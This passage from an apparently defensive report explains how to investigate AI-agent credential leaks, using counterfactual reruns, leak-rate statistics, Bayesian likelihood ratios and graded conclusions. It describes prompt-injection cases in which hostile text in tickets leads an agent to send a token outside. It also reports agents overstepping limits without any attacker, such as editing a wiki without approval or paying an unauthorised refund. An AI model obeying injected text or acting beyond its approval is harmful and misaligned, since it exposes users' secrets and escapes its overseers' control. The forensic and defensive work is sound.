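Removing an attacker's text stopped or reduced the harm in 13 sessions, but removing a third party's text did the same in 21 sessions that had no attacker. *AttriGuard* (2026) defines an indirect injection by its influence on the agent's next call, whatever its wording. Harmless text, such as the bug report that AgentTracer would mistake for an injection, can have the same influence, so an investigator using this method to identify an injection still has to read what was removed.

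*AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, also varies the user's request. It replays a step with either the real request or a neutral substitute, and with either the original tool result or a cleaned one, without letting the calls take effect. If the agent still makes the suspicious call when the request is replaced, but not when the tool result is cleaned, the tool result is probably the cause.

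*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) locates the step where a run went wrong by having the agent redo one decision and everything after it. Redoing an irrelevant early step can seem to prevent a leak, because the agent then also redoes the decisive step. Shah therefore looks for the last step where redoing the decision still changes the outcome. In the example of a support agent that pays an unauthorised refund, this is the decision to refund, not the call that sends the money. The method found the right step in artificial examples where Shah had planted the cause, but a real incident with a long log is much harder. It also identifies only the step at which the agent became committed to the outcome. To find out why, the investigator has to change something the agent had read.

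### How many runs are enough

A rerun without a leak is weak evidence if the leak is rare. If a leak occurs with probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of no leak in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a leak rate of 5%, the chance of no leak in 20 runs is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

| Leak rate per run | Chance of 3 clean runs | Chance of 20 clean runs | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one leak |
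|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 82% | 299 |
| 5% | 86% | 36% | 59 |
| 20% | 51% | 1% | 14 |
| 50% | 13% | Under 0.001% | 5 |

Seeing the leak once also doesn't show that the suspected cause made a difference. Suppose the agent leaks the credential in 5% of runs with the cause and never without it. The difference would be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided Fisher's exact test only if there were at least five leaks, all in runs with the cause. To have an 80% chance of seeing that many, the investigator would need about 134 runs with the cause and the same number without it.

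Small samples can also give a poor estimate of the rate. In ROGUE-AI's replication of an agent that edited a wiki without approval, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 1 of 3 sessions at first and then in 12 of 30. Once the test exists, repeating it is fairly cheap. Running every replication three times in each condition cost $0.54 to $47 per model.

Yun and colleagues, who studied AI readers of agent logs, also tested whether removing the suspected text stopped an incident from recurring. Only one incident was eligible. It recurred in 0 of 2 runs with the text and 0 of 2 without it. The difference is zero, but the researchers rightly called the effect unidentified. Even if the text caused the incident half the time, two runs with it would both be clean 25% of the time. The comparison is informative only if the incident recurs when the text is present. Another 48 runs produced no confirmed incident;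 26 were clean, and the researchers' rules could not settle the other 22.

### Conditions that no longer exist

Investigators may be unable to rerun the agent on the same model because it may be retired before the investigation starts. Requests to a retired model fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, on November 30, 2026. Some cloud platforms set their own retirement dates, so the model may remain available there for longer.

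A silent model replacement is worse than an error, because a rerun under the old name would appear to work while testing a different model. For example, Databricks' *retired models policy* states that calls to Gemini 3.6 Flash go automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash from November 19, 2026.

How much it matters to use a substitute model depends on the suspected cause. In ROGUE-AI, differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between the five models only 2%. A similar model may therefore be good enough to test an unprompted exposure. But it could give a misleading result for an injection, because newer models resist attacks that worked on older ones. The older GPT-4.1-mini reproduced five of eight revised injection exploits, while the current models each reproduced between zero and four. A provider's safety filter can also block the test, as when Claude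 Sonnet 5.5 returned empty replies to the incident condition of 30 replications.

Even the right model rarely produces exactly the same output twice. The temperature setting controls how random a model's choices are, and setting it to zero should make them repeatable. But *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), which collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, found that results still varied at temperature zero. In ten attempts at the same set of tasks, the share one agent solved ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%. When a service processes many requests together, small numerical differences arise that can change a word in the output, and one changed word can lead the agent to take different steps. The newest version of Anthropic's interface no longer accepts a temperature setting. Shah got exact repeats from a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed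 random seed, but most companies' agents use hosted models.

*Agentic Security* (2026) gives a limit on exact repetition. If each decision recurs with a probability of at most κ, two runs of L decisions match completely with a probability of at most κᴸ. At 95% per decision and 40 decisions, that limit is 13%. The investigator only needs the leak to recur, not the whole run, but differences between runs can affect whether it does. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six older models on simulated tools 1,140 times. The models usually chose the same tools in the same order, but varied much more in the arguments they gave them. Yagubyan found that this variation did little harm to the tasks, but in a leak, the argument may determine whether the agent uses a private folder or a public one.

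Web pages change too, so the investigator may have to give the agent the results saved in the log. This works only while the agent makes the same calls as before. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes reruns of web agents in which the researchers removed one action from the list of choices. By the next step, the agents chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time, and only about half of the words on the two pages appeared on both, so the log would soon have had no saved page for the agent's next call.

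Race conditions, in which the result depends on the timing of events, may not recur when the agent is rerun. The flaw in the MCP software kit that sent one user's answer to another would not appear in a thousand reruns with one client. To reproduce it, the investigator has to recreate the overlapping requests.

### What can happen and what did

A successful rerun shows that a suspected cause can produce the leak in the rebuilt setting, but not that it did so in the original incident. For instance, if a hostile comment and a carelessly written skill can each expose the same token in reruns, only the original records can show which copy the thief used.

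The effect also differs from the probability that the cause was responsible. In the example at the start, the token leaked in 30% of runs with the hostile comment and 5% without it, an effect of 25 percentage points. If the comment never prevents a leak that would otherwise happen, 25 of every 30 leaks with the comment present depend on it, and the other five would have happened anyway. So even with a perfect reconstruction, there would be about a one in six chance that the leak would have happened without the comment.

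If the agent in the rerun opens the same file, encodes the token in the same way and posts it to the same place as in the original log, the rerun is much stronger evidence for the suspected cause than if the token leaks by another route.

### Defects that replay without the model

A deterministic defect always gives the same result from the same input and state. If the defect is in ordinary code, the investigator can feed the model's original tool call to the same version of the harness without sampling the model again, and one run may be enough to confirm the defect. Shah similarly records the model's output so that the surrounding code can be rerun exactly.

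Restoring the software is the hard part. Wang, Alam and colleagues cite the system CVE-Genie, which reproduced 428 of 841 published software vulnerabilities at an average cost of $2.77. Its results don't depend on a model's choice during the exploit, but nearly half of the attempts still failed.

In the Gemini CLI example, an investigator could replay the forbidden command in the version that ran on the day of the leak and in version 0.39.1, which enforces the allowlist. If the old version runs the command and the new one refuses it, these two runs confirm the defect. They don't show whether the model would have found another way to publish the token after a refusal. That depends on the model's choices, so the investigator has to test it with repeated runs.

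## How should an investigator weigh incomplete evidence?

Investigators often have only a partial log and cannot rerun the incident, but they still have to say which cause is most likely. The answer depends on how common each cause is and how well it explains the evidence.

### How common each cause is

The catalogue behind the ROGUE-AI replications is one of the few sources with a count of incidents by cause. Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and 199 met their conditions. Of those 199, 72 caused real harm, including 62 that had no attacker and 2 that were prompt injections. Another 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, and 76 of those were prompt injections. The remaining 38 came from vendors' own evaluations and from threat reports.

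An investigator would expect an injection about 85% of the time based on the demonstrations, but about 3% of the time based on cases of real harm. The lower figure is more relevant because a demonstration shows only that an attack can work. Even so, 3% is a poor starting estimate for a leaked credential.

One problem is that the catalogue covers every kind of harm. Of its 72 incidents, 32 involved lost data, the most common harm, and only 10 involved disclosed data. At most two of those 10 could have been injections, but 10 incidents are too few to settle much.

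The catalogue also includes an event only if an agent caused the harm through an action it chose, using a tool. That rule probably excludes most leaks at suppliers and most plain software leaks, such as the debug messages that Chen and colleagues found in hundreds of skills.

Incidents also differ in how likely they are to be reported. The owner of a deleted database notices at once and may well write about it, while a careful thief who steals a key through prompt injection may leave only one odd login, or no trace the owner can see. The true share of injections could therefore be well above 3%, though the size of the gap is unknown.

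A second catalogue, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), describes 487 records of agent-related events. The records most like those in ROGUE-AI are the 81 in which a generative AI system acted and someone suffered real harm. Of these, 34 (42%) had no adversary, compared with 86% in ROGUE-AI. Different rules may explain part of the gap, since ROGUE-AI excludes agents with malicious owners and counts attack campaigns from threat reports separately.

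Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts cannot be used to estimate how often anything happens. One researcher's website is the first source for 75 of the 336 records in their main group, and removing those records raises the share with real harm from 24% to 31%. Their employer sells security products for agents, but the warning is easy to believe because it makes their numbers less useful for sales.

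Public records also contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of their 253 records, usually to fix a number, a date or a model's name, and found 2 whose sources contradicted them. In one of those, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, according to a headline, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. A language model later relabelled the 72 harmful incidents without seeing the earlier labels. Its labels matched the earlier ones in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker, and in 55 on the root cause.

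General breach statistics don't show how credentials leak. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), attackers got in with stolen credentials in 9% of the intrusions whose starting point investigators could identify. But that category typically covers cases in which the first sign of trouble is a login with a valid credential, which is where the investigation of a leak begins.

A company's own history is likely to be a better guide than rates borrowed from another setup. The company can count how often its agents read text from strangers and how often its scanners find secrets that employees committed by mistake. Leak rates also depend on which model the agent uses and how. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested whether phishing messages could get agents to give up credentials. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked them in 31.2% of cases when the task directed it to authenticate, and in 1.8% when it acted without such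 a request. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, leaked them in 76.7% of the directed cases. Phishing differs somewhat from an injected command, but a borrowed rate could clearly be wrong by a factor of ten.

Since no starting figure is reliable, it is sensible to try at least two and see whether the conclusion changes.

### A worked case

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under its rival. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) gives the rule for using it, which is a form of Bayes' rule:

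new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

The following case and its numbers are invented. A token has leaked from an agent that answers public support tickets. The investigator compares the hypothesis that the leak would not have happened without an injection with the hypothesis that it would have happened anyway. Worded this way, the first hypothesis allows that a defect was also necessary.

Suppose an investigator starts by giving prompt injection a 10% chance of being the cause, or odds of 1 to 9. The investigator then searches the tickets that the agent read before the leak and finds hostile text. The investigator estimates that the chance of finding such text was 95% if injection caused the leak, and still 20% if it didn't, because strangers often try injections that fail. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 20, or 4.75, so the odds of injection rise to 4.75 to 9, a probability of about 35%.

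The log then shows that the agent's next call after reading the text sent the token to an outside address. Given that the hostile text was there, the investigator estimates an 80% chance of such a call if the injection caused the leak and a 1% chance if it did not. The ratio is 80, which raises the probability that the injection was the cause to about 98%.

| | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 10% | Starting from 2% |
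|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | – | 10% | 2% |
| Hostile text in material the agent read | 4.75 | 35% | 9% |
| A call carrying the token follows at once | 80 | 98% | 89% |

If the hostile text is the only evidence, injection is still less likely than not, whichever of these figures the investigator starts from. An investigator who started from the 85% in the researchers' demonstrations would put the probability of injection at 97% after finding the text, and might stop looking.

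The timing of the call matters much more. Together the two findings multiply the odds of injection by 380, so anyone who starts with a probability above about 5% ends above 95%. Reporting the result this way lets readers who disagree about the starting probability see whether their disagreement matters.

### Where the numbers come from

The weakest part of the worked case is the guess that a coincidence has a 1% chance. If this agent often looks up tokens and sends them to partner services while answering tickets, the chance could be 10%. The second ratio would then fall from 80 to 8, and the final results to 81% and 44%. An investigator who reported only "98%" would hide how much the result depends on that guess.

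Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, similarly object to experts giving a court a single likelihood ratio. They argue that Bayesian reasoning applies to a person making up their own mind and doesn't justify passing one person's ratio to somebody else. They also want experts to show how much the ratio changes under other reasonable assumptions. For a leak, that means reporting the probabilities used to calculate each ratio, and the ratio that less favourable probabilities would give.

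The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which guides expert witnesses in England and Wales, has rules for how precise an expert should be given the available data. The expert gives a number when the data are good and an order of magnitude when they are limited, for example that the findings are between ten and a hundred times more probable under one account than under another. An expert who has only experience to go on uses words and says that another expert might differ. Most judgements about agent leaks rest on experience, though reruns can supply measured rates for some of them.

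*A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors* (Dudbridge, 2022) describes a way to put ratios into words, based on drawing balls from an urn that contains either only black balls or equal numbers of black and white. Each black ball doubles the ratio in favour of the all-black urn. The statistician Royall called three black balls in a row (a ratio of 8) "fairly strong" evidence and five (a ratio of 32) "strong". On that scale, the hostile text in the worked case is equivalent to a little more than two black balls, and the call that followed it is equivalent to more than six.

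The Regulator also asks experts to assign these probabilities before they examine anything. Doing the same would help in a leak investigation, because an investigator who has already seen a suspicious call will find it hard to judge fairly how likely that call would have been without an injection. A second person can assign probabilities without seeing the first person's. Neither needs to know which explanation the company's lawyers or the software vendor would prefer.

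Investigators can easily confuse the chance of finding hostile text if an injection caused the leak with the chance that an injection caused the leak if they find hostile text. In the worked case, the first is 95% and the second is only 35%. Lawyers call this confusion the prosecutor's fallacy.

### A log that nobody kept, and a log with nothing in it

Suppose the harness in the worked case never saved the tickets the agent read. A search for hostile text would then find none whether or not there was an injection, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of an injection stays at 10%. The missing log is a reason to doubt the whole investigation, but it doesn't favour any cause.

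Now suppose the log is complete, including tool results, memory and hidden text, and the same search finds nothing. The chance of that result is 5% if an injection caused the leak and 80% if it did not. This ratio of 1 to 16 lowers the probability of injection from 10% to about 0.7%.

Most logs are somewhere in between. If this one kept a random half of the tickets, finding nothing would lower the probability only to about 6%.

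Thompson and Scurich (2018), in *When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?*, discuss the same problem in older branches of forensic science. They think experts are often too quick to dismiss a search that found no trace by saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Finding no trace is still a result, and its weight depends on how likely the search was to find a trace if one had been there.

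The wording of the report matters too. The Forensic Science Regulator treats "I found none of the material" as a fact, but "None of the material was present" may not be one. Similarly, an investigator can report finding no hostile text in the saved tickets and state what share of all the tickets this covers. Concluding that there was no prompt injection requires the complete log.

A missing record can be evidence if someone removed it. A single missing ticket whose neighbours are still there is more likely if an attacker was covering their tracks than if the system deletes old tickets every month. The investigator should find out how the system normally deletes records before giving the gap any weight.

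### Stopping too early

Hostile text is striking, so an investigator who finds some may stop searching too soon. The search has to continue to the calls the agent made after reading it, and to the other places that held a copy of the token, because the text may have had no effect. Public projects attract many attempts, and well-known exploits rarely worked on current models in the ROGUE-AI replications. If an agent obeys one hostile ticket in 50, 98% of the hostile tickets in its history had no effect.

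A known bug can mislead in the same way. Suppose 90% of similar companies run a version of a tool server with a published flaw. If the flaw caused the leak, the investigator is certain to find that version on the machine, but the chance is still 90% if something else did. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.1, so finding the version is very weak evidence that the flaw was the cause, although not finding it would rule the flaw out. To show that the bug was triggered, the investigator needs a trace that the bug would leave and normal operation would not, such as an answer in the log that belongs to another user's request.

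The investigator also has to ask whether another cause would explain the same finding equally well. In the worked case, "not injection" covers a defect, a bad setting, the agent's own choice and every other cause, and the 1% is an average over all of them. If the investigator knows that the installed version of the harness attaches the token to every outgoing request, then a call carrying the token was nearly certain with or without the hostile text, and the ratio drops from 80 to about 1.

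### One finding counted several times

An investigator might find the hostile text in the ticket system, the agent's log, and an alert from a scanner that reads the log. All three records come from the same text, so they count as one finding. Multiplying the odds by 4.75 once for each record would raise the probability from 10% to 92%, instead of the correct 35%.

The less obvious cases involve a shared source of error. Suppose ten entries in one log each look ten times more probable if an injection caused the leak than if something else did. If the entries were independent, together they would multiply the odds of injection by ten billion. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that whoever collected the evidence copied the log of a different run, in which an injection did happen. All ten entries would then appear whatever caused the leak under investigation. The log's entries together therefore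 can't multiply the odds by more than about 100, however many there are.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect in legal evidence, archaeological evidence and tests of prime numbers. Even a low rate of shared failure made high confidence very difficult to reach. In some cases more agreement should lower confidence, because perfect agreement suggests that something is wrong with the source. One record from an independent source, such as the issuer's log or a network capture, can therefore be worth more than ten more lines from the agent's log.

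Expert opinions can share a source as well. If a vendor's advisory, a news story and a consultant's report all rely on one researcher's account, they count as one piece of evidence.

### Four grades of conclusion

Most readers of an incident report want to know what to do and how sure the investigator is, and a percentage can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. *Toward a unified methodology for preliminary digital evidence assessment* (AlBusaidi, Mat Kiah and Abdul Waha) proposes graded wording for digital evidence. It combines Bayesian reasoning with a "Certainty Scale" so that different examiners describe similar evidence in similar terms.

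For credential leaks, four grades are probably enough.

| Grade | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Records of the incident itself show the cause acting at each step to the exposure. A rerun, a replay or the logic of the system shows that the leak needed it. Records that would have revealed the main rivals do not. | The log shows the harness running a command that the allowlist forbade, the command's output made the token public, and a replay on the repaired version refuses the command. |
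| Probable | The cause is more likely than all its rivals together from every reasonable starting figure. At least one finding is specific to this incident. The report names the missing step. | The theft of Cline's publishing token probably began with an injection, but the intruder's first step is unclear. |
| Possible | The cause was present and could have exposed this secret, but the evidence does not clearly favour it. | A company ran an affected version of the MCP software kit with several clients on one connection, and no record shows an answer going astray. |
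| Undetermined | The records that would separate the remaining causes are missing or contradict each other. | A stranger used the key, and the agent's logs from before that day no longer exist. |

The worked case would be graded "probable" if the investigator first confirmed that this agent hardly ever sends tokens out in normal work. The final figures of 98% and 89% would then stand. They fell to 81% and 44% when one guess changed, and 44% would not meet the standard. A rerun with harmless text in place of the hostile text, together with records that rule out a second copy of the token, could raise the grade to "established".

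The investigator should grade each condition separately, since a leak can have several necessary causes. "Defect established, injection possible" is an acceptable finding, because the vendor can repair the defect even if the investigator doesn't know why the agent made the request.

These grades describe how likely a cause is, so they depend on both the starting figure and the evidence. An expert witness in England and Wales should describe only the strength of the evidence and leave the rest to the court. If a report may end up in court, the investigator can give the likelihood ratios separately from the grade. Readers should not turn a grade back into a number, because "probable" could mean 75% in one case and 97% in another.

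A finding of "undetermined" needs as much explanation as the other grades. The report should list the causes that the evidence excludes, the causes that are still open, and the record that would have decided between those. Companies tend to leave such cases out of their statistics. Mandiant's breakdown of how intruders got in, for instance, covers only investigations where someone could identify the entry method. If prompt injections leave fewer records than misplaced keys do, a company that counts only its solved cases will underestimate how common injection is and carry that error into its next investigation.

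Even an established finding can turn out to be wrong, so the investigator should date the report and state what evidence would change the finding. Trend Micro, for example, had to revise its start date for the Context.ai intrusion.

### What to repair while the cause is unknown

The leaked credential must be replaced immediately, along with any others that the same agent, machine or supplier could reach. Before changing anything else, the investigator should copy the machine's disk, the installed skills and tool servers, the settings and every log. Updating the harness may fix the flaw, but it also overwrites the version needed for a replay.

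Repairs that work against several causes should come next. Moving live credentials to an account the agent cannot use and narrowing what each token allows both help against injection, many defects and the agent's own choices. Holding public posts and outgoing files for approval can catch a leak from any cause before the secret gets out, as long as it leaves through the agent's own calls.

Wang and colleagues tested defences of this sort on replications with and without an attacker, for harms of every kind.

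| Defence | Harmful sessions, all five models | After the action changed form |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated user confirms actions | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |
| Allowlists, narrower credentials and similar checks | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |

The last column covers variants in which the same harmful action took a form the check might not recognise, such as a request for account balances as an attachment instead of in a message. Many of the ordinary checks missed them. Confirmation would probably do worse in practice, because the simulated user approved only what the task required, and a real person may approve requests without reading them. Confirmation can also prevent a model from finishing tasks. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks with it and 94 of 234 without any defence, although the other four models finished a larger share of their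 tasks with it than without.

A repair can be worthwhile even if it addresses an unlikely cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a skill is malicious, and a second leak would cost $100,000. If removing the skill would prevent that leak, removal is worth up to $10,000, and it normally costs far less. Rewriting the whole harness on a 10% suspicion would be harder to justify.

Replacement credentials can also help find the cause. If the old key was in a configuration file, an automated job and a supplier's system, the company can issue a different new key for each, with only the access it needs. If a thief uses one, the issuer's log will show which copy was stolen, as it would with a canary. The company should also close the gaps in its agent logs, so that the cause of a second leak doesn't remain "undetermined" for the same reason as the first.
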